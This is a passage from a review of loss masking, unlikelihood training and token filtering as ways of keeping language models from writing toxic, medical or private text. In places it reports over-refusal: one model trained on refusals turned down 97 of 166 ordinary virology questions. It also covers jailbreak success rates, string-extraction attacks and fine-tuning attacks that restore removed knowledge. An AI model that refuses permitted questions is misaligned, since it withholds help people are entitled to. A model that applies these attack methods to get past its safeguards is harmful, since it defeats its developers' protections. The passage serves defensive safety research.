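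None of this prevents the leak that Roger found. His model did have an alternative, the random passwords, and it learned to avoid the penalised ones after "regular". The leak was possible because the penalised text contained information that the model had no other way to learn. A wrong step in a maths solution rarely contains such information, because the model came up with the step. But an agent's transcript can include what the agent found in a file or database, as in Roger's example of the software bug. Penalising that transcript could teach the model what the agent found, even though the model wrote the attempt.

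## Toxic posts and author names trained with masked and unlikelihood losses

Wang and colleagues designed Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) to let a model learn from text it is trained not to produce, which Roger saw as a danger. They tested a masked version and an unlikelihood version of the method on both toxic Reddit posts and the names of invented authors.

### Two kinds of token

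A classifier first labels each stretch of text as high-risk or low-risk. The loss for a document is then

Σ −log p(xᵢ) over the low-risk tokens + Σ g(xᵢ) over the high-risk tokens,

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading everything before it. Masked SLUNG sets g to zero, and Unlikelihood SLUNG sets it to −log(1 − p(xᵢ)).

A model can generate high-risk text if it gives high-risk tokens a high probability. It understands such text, in Wang and colleagues' sense, if it can predict the low-risk text that follows. A model could in principle do one well and the other badly, although both depend on the same weights.

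### Reddit posts at the end of OLMo's training

The toxicity experiment used OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its developers released its training data and copies of the model saved during training, so Wang and colleagues could load copy 737 of 738 and repeat the last 1,020 training steps with the original settings. Those steps cover about 4 billion tokens, a little over a thousandth of the full run if the copies are evenly spaced.

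OLMo's developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the final documents with Reddit text from 2023 that failed the same filter, about 212 million tokens or 5% of the total. Much of this text is harmless, because a few sentences can make a whole document fail. They therefore scored each sentence from 0 to 1 with the toxicity classifier used for OLMo's data and sorted them into three bands.

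| Model | Not toxic (below 0.0001), 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M tokens | Definitely toxic (above 0.99), 34M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised |

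The control is the finished OLMo 1B. The researchers trained each of the other four models three times, each time with a different data order and selection of posts.

The two SLUNG versions use different losses and also treat different sentences as high-risk. Wang and colleagues tried penalising the middle band too, which contains many harmless sentences, but this slightly degraded the model. Masking a harmless sentence means the model misses a chance to learn from it, while penalising it trains the model against normal language.

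Labelling by sentence also makes the mask coarser than in the earlier example of the deleted comment. If the classifier flagged "The user called her a worthless idiot and the moderator deleted the comment", the mask would remove the loss on the moderator's action as well as on the insult. The model could then learn about the insult only from later sentences.

### Recognising toxic comments and writing them

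The researchers had each model continue 2,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) using greedy decoding. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

To measure understanding, they trained linear probes on the output of the model's last layer to separate toxic from harmless comments. They used 8,000 comments from CivilComments, a labelled dataset, for training and 2,000 for testing. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. They averaged the scores of three probes for each model.

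The toxic baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. The control generated the least but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Both SLUNG versions recognised them better than the toxic baseline did.

The low-risk baseline is the most useful comparison for the masked model. Both learned to predict the harmless Reddit sentences, but the masked model could also read 115 million tokens of more toxic sentences, with no loss on them. Of the two, only the masked model improved on the control's recognition. This is good evidence that text can change what a model represents even when there is no loss on it.

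It is less obvious why masking beats ordinary training on the same posts. Ordinary loss trains the model's representation of a toxic word largely to predict the next toxic word. With a mask, most of the training signal for that representation comes from the harmless sentences that follow, as described in the first section. This may help the model distinguish insults from other text more clearly, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

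The unlikelihood penalty also trains the model to recognise toxic sentences, because the model must do so to make toxic words less likely without making all words less likely. The unlikelihood version's probe score is therefore weaker evidence about what a model learns from text it only reads.

The researchers then instruction-tuned each model with one pass over 150,000 examples. All the models became better at recognising toxic comments. As before, no other model beat either of the two SLUNG versions on both scores.

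### The cost of the penalty

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted new text from Dolma (OLMo's original training data) and new harmless Reddit text. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Dolma | Harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
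| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

None of the methods hurt general prediction, but the unlikelihood penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its gain over the control from Reddit training was only about half the masked model's.

The toxic baseline is a closer comparison because it was trained on the same three bands of text as the unlikelihood model and differed only in the loss on the definitely toxic sentences, which are less than 1% of the 4 billion tokens. Switching those sentences from ordinary loss to the unlikelihood penalty raised perplexity from 17.41 to 17.91.

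One would expect this from penalising whole sentences, because much of the penalty falls on ordinary words, as it did with contradictory lines of dialogue. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the penalty moves the model away from Reddit-like text in general. They say masking may be preferable where harmless and high-risk text come from the same source. A model that writes a moderator's replies would be such a case.

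Masking also scaled better than unlikelihood training as the amount of toxic text grew, although unlikelihood training did well with small amounts. In a smaller test, with 1 billion training tokens and one run per setting, the researchers varied the toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens. With more of it, both the toxic baseline and the masked model got better at recognizing toxic text. The masked model's output also became more toxic, but much less so than the baseline's.

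### Authors the model can describe but rarely names

The second experiment roughly simulates the case of copyrighted text, which a model might be allowed to know about but not reproduce. It used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, so OLMo could not have learned about them before. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on only the answers for three epochs, with three random seeds, and masked or penalised the authors' names. They then asked the model the questions.

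GPT-4o judged whether each answer was fully correct, or at least contained some correct information not already in the question. An answer counted as naming an author if it included the first or last name of any author in the dataset.

| Training | Names an author | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
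| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the untrained model falsely described her as an actress. The model trained with ordinary loss began its answer with her name and correctly said that she writes chick lit. The masked model gave the same fact but started with "She". The untrained model has a high rate of naming because it copies names from the questions.

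The masked and penalised models were about equally accurate (20.8% and 22.3%, a difference within the reported uncertainty). Both were less accurate than the model trained with ordinary loss, possibly because writing the name helps recall. In training, the facts often came directly after the name. A model that opens with "Roshni Rahman is best known for" recreates that context, while one that opens with "She" has to rely on the name in the question.

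### Why masking made names rarer

The masked loss doesn't penalise names, yet the model used them far less after training than before. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a token can be enough to discourage it. The way the loss is calculated may explain the drop more specifically.

Suppose half of the training answers begin with a certain author's name, 30% with "She" and 20% with "Her". Ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives these openings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the name is masked, the answers that begin with it have no effect on the first prediction. The loss is then lowest when "She" has a probability of 0.6, "Her" has 0.4 and the name has zero. Each time "She" is the correct word, training lowers the probability of the alternatives, including the name.

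A mask can therefore suppress a word when acceptable words appear in the same position in other examples, but not where every continuation is masked. In the Reddit experiment, the classifier labelled whole sentences, so the model received no training on how to continue a toxic sentence once it had begun. If a user supplies the first half of an insult, the masked model's continuation depends on what it learned earlier. The penalty applies at those positions, so it may work better against such prompts, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the two versions separately on these prompts.

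The experiment also lacks a model trained with the names removed. That model could not connect a fact to a particular author, but it could guess well by learning what kinds of answers the dataset contains. The gap between its score and 20.8% would show how much the masked model gained from reading the names. The untrained model is a poor substitute because it was never trained on answers like these.

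Hiding names is an incomplete analogy for copyright, because protecting prose is harder. In one sample, the penalised model described an author's reviews with the phrase "the sensitivity with which he handles complex themes", copied exactly from its training data, where those words carried ordinary loss. To keep a model from reciting a novel, a developer would have to mask or penalise the prose itself, which might leave little low-risk text nearby for the model to learn from.

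### Does SLUNG separate understanding from generating?

Wang and colleagues say that SLUNG decouples a model's ability to understand text from its ability to generate it. Their results show that the loss on toxic text affects how much of it a model writes, and that a model can learn to recognise such text without that loss. The degree of separation depends on what the tests measure.

A linear probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information about toxicity from the model after seeing 8,000 labelled examples, but not that the model itself uses this information, for instance to answer an abusive message calmly. Wang and colleagues also used probes on the instruction-tuned models, although they could have asked those models directly whether a comment was abusive.

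*CausalDetox* (2026) shows that attention heads, the units that compute attention in each layer of a transformer, can carry information about toxicity without causing toxic output. It compared two ways of ranking the heads in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the 12 heads ranked highest by toxicity probes increased toxic output by 3.1%, while switching off the 12 chosen by a causal measure reduced it by 10%.

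SLUNG's probes read the output of the model's last layer. When a transformer processes later words, it uses the results of earlier layers, but it uses the last layer's output at each position only to predict the next word there. The probes therefore found the information about toxicity in the same numbers the model uses to choose its next word. That information is available for writing insults as well as for recognising them, and training seems to have changed the model's tendency to use it.

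The generation test is also limited by its use of greedy decoding. A model could give an insult a probability of 0.3 in many places and never write it, but would write it often if its words were sampled. Perplexity on toxic text would have tested the stated aim more directly, but the paper reports perplexity only on Dolma and harmless Reddit posts.

Perspective API also measures toxicity imperfectly. *RealToxicityPrompts*, which used the same scorer, warns that it may rely too much on particular words, missing subtle bias and flagging harmless text. A model that learned to avoid swear words but not contempt would score as less toxic than it is.

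In the test with up to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model became somewhat more toxic as it read more toxic text, which is direct evidence that the separation is incomplete. The cause is hard to identify with one run per setting. The model may have learned toxic behavior from text it only read, or the classifier may have left some hostile sentences unmasked.

No one seems to have directly replicated SLUNG, but researchers raised related concerns in 2026. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a model may form useful representations of masked text, which is a drawback if the developer wants the model to stay ignorant of it. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which applies loss masks to private data, says the masks provide no formal privacy guarantee because the model still reads the masked tokens. Yuan and colleagues, who list SLUNG among existing masking methods,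 found a type of corrupted text for which masking repaired none of the damage. A later section covers that experiment.

### Toxic text with the ordinary loss

The toxic baseline looks bad in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but other work suggests that its faults may be easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They used ordinary loss on all of it and trained two models at each level.

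The models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. Linear probes on the attention heads of the 25% model were more accurate on average than those on the clean model, though only by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy. These results, from a model trained on toxic text throughout pretraining, agree with SLUNG's results on recognition.

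The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One technique, steering, uses the probes to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

| Pretraining data | Untreated | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
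|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after each treatment. Strong steering raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. Under steering, 4chan text helped most when it made up 10% of the data. After supervised fine-tuning, the treatment most like Wang and colleagues' instruction tuning, the two models were almost equally toxic, with scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model.

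Li and colleagues did not mask any text, and Wang and colleagues did not use steering or DPO. A masked model might recognize toxic text well, produce little of it from the start, and respond even better to later steering or DPO. But steering may work so well because the model has learned to write toxic text, which gives the probes a clearer direction to suppress. Steering a masked model trained on the same 4chan data would help settle this.

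### Training a model on the answers it should refuse

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that a model refuses more accurately if it has learned to predict the answers it should refuse to give. This goes against the idea behind SLUNG. Their method puts a special token before hazardous sentences about biology during further pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns to give hazardous answers after the token and to refuse some of the same questions without it. The company that runs the model never supplies the token in normal use.

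This reduced the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights from 79.2% to 17.9% on hazardous biology questions, and its average accuracy on three groups of harmless questions from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals without the hazardous answers lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 1.9%, but the model then refused so many harmless questions that its average on them dropped to 47.9%. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the model that had also learned the answers refused 33.

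Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions (correlation 0.54). This supports the claim, which Wang and colleagues would also accept, that knowledge helps a model refuse selectively.

It is still unclear whether the model has to learn that knowledge by predicting the answers, because the study has no version that reads them with the loss masked. Masking the answers in this fine-tuning data would not be a fair test, because each answer comes at the end of its example and the model would learn nothing from it. A fair test would need unmasked text after the hazardous answer, such as an explanation of why it is dangerous.

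The two approaches also protect against different attackers. The special token is meant for models that a company runs on its own computers, and Lee and colleagues say their method does not cover attackers who have the weights. Wang and colleagues object to Korbak and colleagues' tags on similar grounds, and hope that a model never trained to write such text would be safer.

### Jailbreaks and further fine-tuning

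Wang and colleagues did not test that hope, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks and training with SLUNG from scratch to future work. Their model started from a nearly finished OLMo 1B, which had already learned from trillions of tokens that must have included some insults the filter missed. SLUNG therefore had to change the model's existing behavior in the last thousandth of its training, which is a different task from preventing the model from learning that behavior.

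Li and colleagues ran the most closely related jailbreak tests, using prompts optimised against the models' weights. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 prompts per model, the difference between these two lower rates could easily be due to chance. Exposure to toxic text gave no protection by itself, but these models had learned to write that text, so the result is weak evidence about models trained with masking.

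*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides some evidence about how penalties affect later fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from web text and pretrained models with up to a billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and measured how much text each one needed to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text.

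At a billion weights, the model trained with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, and the penalised model needed 2.09 million, roughly 20 times as many. Loss on general text hardly changed, although the penalised model became somewhat worse at biology questions. Two million tokens is still a small barrier, about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

Gradient ascent did much less damage here than it has done to finished models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this is because the ordinary training between the penalties keeps supporting useful predictions. In a test with 113 million weights, ascent gave a better balance than six other losses, which did not include unlikelihood. Penalising whole documents also gave more resistance than penalising only the medical words. Whole-document penalties required 3.05 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone at the same model size, while two word-level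 versions required 2.43 and 2.94 times as much. However, the word-level penalties did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology.

These results may not hold for SLUNG, because the two methods have opposite aims. Glarou and Jaggi want the model to learn as little as possible about the penalised subject, and they give it no acceptable text that representing the subject would help it predict. A SLUNG model learns to represent toxic text well, so fine-tuning it to write insults may take less training.

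## Medical and private text masked or removed during pretraining

Wang and colleagues counted it as a success when masked text improved what their models could recognise. That result would be a failure for a developer who wants a model to know nothing about a subject, such as how to make a biological weapon.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried both masking and removal on the same subject. Only masking lets the model read the text, so comparing the two gives the most direct evidence so far of how much a model learns from text it reads but isn't trained to predict.

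### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure, and Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train large ones, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to keep their models from learning it while preserving everything else, especially biology, which represents useful knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

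The models were transformers in six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Each was trained on a compute-optimal amount of text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Medical text is scattered across such pages, so filtering whole documents is imprecise. A token-level classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of the documents, but medical tokens exceeded a tenth of the text in only 37%. A separate document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still leave medical passages in many of the others.

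### Finding the medical tokens

Large collections of text with every medical word marked are hard to find, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. One Claude model described what each feature responded to, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

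A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features at least four standard deviations above the mean. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token that activates at least one of the features at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens are added. In "insert the catheter", for example, "catheter" might meet the first threshold, and the label would then spread to the other two words.

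Running a model with 9 billion weights over all the training text would take too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on the labels. It combines two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words after "virus" may be needed to tell whether a page is about influenza or computer security. A linear probe on the activations of both models estimates how likely each token is to be medical. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. This score combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

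### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Suppose the classifier flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and called his wife". Removal replaces each of those three words with a placeholder token that carries no loss. A model trained with masking can still use the flagged words to predict "called his wife", while a model trained with removal can use only the placeholders, which indicate that something medical happened.

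Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's slowdown, which is the computation used to train it divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. They estimated the unfiltered model's computation from a curve of loss on medical papers against training computation, plotted from unfiltered models of different sizes. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents at every size.

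The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably depends on extending the curve past the models that define it. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights, computation grows with the square of that number. A seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would then correspond to an unfiltered model of about 22 million weights, well below the smallest in the series. The figure also applies to removing text, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of a loss mask.

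In experiments on models of up to 521 million weights, starting the mask 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than masking from the start. This is a reason to doubt that masking only at the end of training, as in the SLUNG experiment, could prevent a model from learning about a subject.

### Exams instead of loss

Rathi and Radford caution that measuring loss on medical text favours masking. Masking takes away the training that would lower this loss, so a masked model will score badly even if it has learned a lot about medicine. Removing the text takes away the same training. A high loss shows that a model is bad at writing medical text, but the developer wants to know whether the model could help someone with a medical problem.

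They therefore trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions and tested them on medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. On the licensing exam and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering.

Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or in the humanities. Some decline in biology is hard to avoid because medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary. In a separate test on models with 521 million weights, the researchers varied the share of tokens they filtered out from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than models trained with document filtering.

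Near-chance scores are good evidence that neither masking nor removal left much usable medical knowledge, at least in models of this size. They can't show which treatment left more, because a model that knew even less would still score near chance.

The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude judge the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and three to four times less relevant and coherent. One of five randomly chosen questions asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning. The masked model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media, while the removal model described botulism as a new kind of cell. The masked model's answer would be a fair one about bulimia, and text about eating disorders probably stayed in the training data because psychiatry didn't count as medicine.

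In two other answers, the masked model seems to show more medical knowledge. It linked lung cancer to smoking, while the removal model recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight. It also linked diabetes to diet and exercise. But it called a blood clot in an artery an infection, while the removal model at least mentioned poor blood flow. Five answers are too few to tell which model has more medical knowledge, and some of the better ones may come from health advice the classifier missed.

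### How quickly the models relearn medicine

The difference between masking and removal is clearer under fine-tuning. To model an attacker who obtains a model's weights and trains it on medical papers, Rathi and Radford measured how much text each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a fully trained model. RMU pushes the model's activations on medical text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text close to their original values.

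At 1.8 billion weights, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens for relearning as the RMU model. The masked model needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the removal model needed 13 times as many, which is more than four times the masked model's total.

This gap could arise because the loss on later, harmless words trained the masked model's representations of the medical words, which fine-tuning can build on. The removal model rarely saw those words and has to learn to read them from the beginning. Since the masked model did so badly on the exams, reading the medical words probably prepared it to learn medicine later without teaching it much medicine.

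The placeholder may explain part of the gap. A model trained on text that always replaces medical terms with placeholders has to unlearn that pattern before it can write a medical paper. Deleting the words without leaving a placeholder would help separate these explanations, but it would break the sentences even more.

The attack also shows that a model can have a high loss on medical text and still retain medical knowledge. The RMU model began with a loss of 10.73 on the medical test papers, three times that of the removal model, yet it was the first to catch up with the unfiltered model. Its medical knowledge was still in the weights, and a few steps of training restored much of it.

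These tests measure knowledge stored in a model's weights. A model that can search the web may find a medical text and read it while answering. Rathi and Radford cite a finding by O'Brien and colleagues that document filtering gives little protection in that situation, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. A masked model might be less protected than a removal model here, since it was trained throughout pretraining to use medical passages to predict the text that follows, but Rathi and Radford did not compare the two in this situation.

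### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Models with less toxic text in their training data were worse at detecting toxicity, so a model that knows little about medicine might also be worse at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

On new health questions, the removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When the models only had to produce a single refusal token, the removal model again did best and the masked model matched the unfiltered one.

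The researchers think that a filtered model can recognize medical text because such text is unfamiliar to it. This wouldn't work for insults, whose words also appear in harmless sentences. Their hypothesis would also explain why masking brought no improvement, since a masked model reads medical words throughout pretraining and they are therefore more familiar to it.

Linear probes support this account. Probes on the filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in the smallest models, token filtering made it much harder for a probe to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering seem to represent medicine as one large unfamiliar area with little detail inside it.

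The refusal result is limited because Rathi and Radford's models only had to refuse a whole subject, while those of Lee and colleagues had to tell hazardous biology questions from ordinary ones. A developer who can accept blocking all of medicine might prefer to remove medical text, but one who needs to block only some medical questions has reason to let the model learn more medicine.

### When the labels are wrong

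These methods depend on the classifier's accuracy. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and found that the first few errors did the most harm and later ones did progressively less. They could partly make up for a weak classifier by having it flag more text. This removes nearly all the medical tokens along with some harmless ones. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though its general performance drops somewhat.

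The classifier can be trained on fairly crude labels. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were almost as useful as those trained on labels for single tokens. This matters for subjects where no sparse autoencoder has features fine enough to pick out the dangerous words.

Another way to handle bad labels is to confine what the model learns from unwanted material to weights the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small set of weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. The model predicts flagged text with the ordinary loss, but only the reserved weights are updated. On clearly harmless text, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to predict that text without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method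 tolerates missed labels because, once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unflagged text on that subject mostly updates them too. In a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, although training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the biology, the same number as after strict document filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The main advantage over filtering is therefore the tolerance of bad labels. Loss masking offers no comparable way to delete what a model learns from reading masked text, because the loss on later words can update any weight.

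### Choosing private strings by surprise

Passwords and account numbers are also hard to select, because they belong to no topic that a classifier could learn. *Surprise Masking*, by Riya Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI, relies on private strings being hard to predict. A publicly available model that has never seen the private data first computes its next-token loss on every token. The software then masks the high-loss text for the model in training.

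The software averages the loss over every run of four consecutive tokens and selects the runs whose average is above a threshold. Suppose the public model gives each token of ordinary code a probability of 0.8 and each token of a password 0.01, for losses of 0.22 and 4.61. A run with one password token then averages 1.32, and a run with two averages 2.41. With a threshold of 2, the software selects every run with at least two password tokens.

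Masking all the tokens in those runs would also mask ordinary code on either side of the password. For private values in code, Tyagi and colleagues therefore mask a token only if all four runs that contain it are above the threshold. In the example, this keeps the code unmasked but also leaves the first and last tokens of the password unmasked, because each of them belongs to one run with three ordinary tokens. Finally, the software masks exact copies of any selected string elsewhere in the same person's data. Otherwise, the model could still learn a password from a copy that was easier to predict.

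### Extracting the masked strings

The main test used 11,250 programming chats written by a language model. In 10,000 of them, the code contained one of 100 invented private values (usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery passwords). Each value appeared in 100 chats. The code used ExStruct, a programming library released after the training data of GPT-OSS-20B, the open OpenAI model fine-tuned in the test, was collected. The model could solve none of the ExStruct tasks before fine-tuning, so the test could measure how much masking reduced what it learned.

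After training, a simulated attacker gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. Extraction succeeded if any continuation came close to the missing part. Without a mask, the attacker recovered 66.3% of the values. At the strongest setting, which masked about 98% of the private tokens, the attacker recovered 2.3%. Masking the same number of tokens at random didn't reduce extraction.

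Some kinds of value remained easier to extract than others. With the strongest mask, the attacker recovered no usernames, folder paths or recovery passwords, but did recover 9.3% of the account numbers. With a weaker setting that masked 79% of the private tokens, the attacker could recover 21.3% of all values, including 36% of the folder paths. Paths consist largely of ordinary words, so the public model assigns them higher probability and an attacker can complete them more easily.

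The results were similar in pretraining. For a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on web text and code, extraction fell from 97% without a mask to 2% with the strongest mask.

The most informative experiment on what a model learns from reading masked text used perfect labels, so it masked every private token and no others. The model read each value in 100 chats and went through the chats twice, yet the attacker recovered none of the 100 values in any of three training runs. In Roger's experiment, by contrast, the penalised passwords leaked slightly.

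The attack tests only whether the model can complete a value when given part of it and nothing else. It doesn't test whether the model would recognise a leaked password or connect an account number with its owner, either of which a model might do without being able to write the string.

### Hiding the strings as well

Tyagi and colleagues kept the strongest setting fixed and compared the loss mask with other ways of treating the same tokens. Coding success is the share of tasks for which at least one of five solutions worked.

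| Treatment of the selected tokens | Approximate extraction | Exact extraction | Coding success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.3% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| Loss masked | 2.3% | 0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden from later tokens, loss kept | 4% | 3% | 50.0% |
| Loss masked and hidden from later tokens | 4% | 0% | 67.7% |
| Gradient reduced to a quarter | 32% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Whole chat dropped | 2% | 0% | 28.0% |

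The first two rows average three training runs and each of the others comes from one, so small differences mean little. The higher coding score with the loss masked could be due to chance, but the effect of dropping whole chats is too large to dismiss. Only 293 chats contained no selected tokens, and the model went through them about 77 times to fill the same training schedule. Some of the damage may come from this repetition, but a developer with no other data on the library would have the same problem.

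Reducing the gradient to a quarter left almost a third of the values recoverable. When a string appears in a hundred examples, even small updates towards it add up, so removing the loss is safer than reducing it.

Hiding the strings while keeping their loss also made extraction rare, which is surprising because the model was still trained to predict them. A likely reason is that the model had to predict each token of a password without seeing the password's earlier tokens, so it never learned to continue a partial password, which is what the attacker supplies. An attacker who supplied the surrounding code instead might have more success.

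Once the loss was masked, also hiding the strings brought no measurable benefit. In the medical models, however, removal made relearning much harder than masking did. This difference probably comes partly from the content of the text. Most later words in a medical article depend on its medical terms, so the loss on those words trains the model to represent the terms well. A password's exact characters don't help a model predict the code that follows, so it has no reason to store them. The tests also differ, because Tyagi and colleagues did not fine-tune their masked models on the private values to see whether the models relearned them faster.

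### Habits of style

Besides private strings, code can contain its writer's recognisable habits. In a second experiment, Tyagi and colleagues invented ten programmers, each with one harmless quirk, such as ending every line with a semicolon or putting double brackets around expressions. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 4,000 of these programmers' solutions and checked whether the code it generated showed the quirks. For this test, the software compared each short run of tokens with its neighbours instead of using one threshold for all the text.

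After training without a mask on thousands of programs full of quirks, the model produced a quirk in at least one of five solutions on 23.6% of tasks. Surprise Masking lowered this to 1.3%, and masking with perfect labels to 1.0%. When the researchers pretrained GPT-2 on thousands of such programs, masking with perfect labels reduced the rate from 32.4% to 2.2%.

A habit of style is closer than a password to the behaviour that worries safety researchers, so this is some evidence that a model can read examples of a behaviour, without being trained to predict them, and not adopt it. But the quirks are superficial, and every one has a normal alternative. The test also began from plain requests for code, and a model whose prompt already had a semicolon at the end of every line might well continue the pattern.

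### Where surprise is a poor guide

Surprise Masking can't distinguish private text from text that is merely new. In the fine-tuning test on quirks, the mildest setting left coding success at 38.3%, about the same as without a mask. Stronger settings barely reduced the quirks any further, but they lowered coding success to 20.6% and then 13.9% because they masked more of the code the model needed to learn.

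The method also works poorly on personal information in general. On PIIBench, a collection of texts with 82 kinds of personal detail, its best version reached an F1 score of 0.286, compared with 0.785 for a classifier trained for the task. Many names, dates and places in ordinary prose are easy to predict, while many harmless phrases are hard to predict. The researchers recommend testing the method on a labelled sample first, and using a different method if no threshold catches enough of the private text without masking too much of the rest.

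## Corrupted text used as target, as context, or as both

Surprise Masking uses a token's loss to decide whether a model should learn to predict it, but that loss reflects only the token's role as a target, not as context. Yuan and colleagues separated the two roles by putting wrong words in training text and controlling whether the model was trained to predict them, read them as context, or both.

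### One wrong word in two copies of a text

The experiment uses two copies of each training text. The model reads the context copy, c, and has to predict the words in the target copy, y. The loss is

Σ −log p(yᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁).

In ordinary training, the context and target copies of a text are identical. In the paper's example, the corruption replaces the word between "My Tasks will" and "you to the tasks" with "lead", in one copy or both.

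| Condition | Word to predict after "My Tasks will" | Word the model reads before predicting "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original |
| Target-only noise | "lead" | Original |
| Context-only noise | Original | "lead" |
| Standard noise | "lead" | "lead" |

Context-only noise and loss masking both avoid training the model to predict the wrong word. Context-only noise still trains it to predict the right word at that position, whereas a mask removes the loss there.

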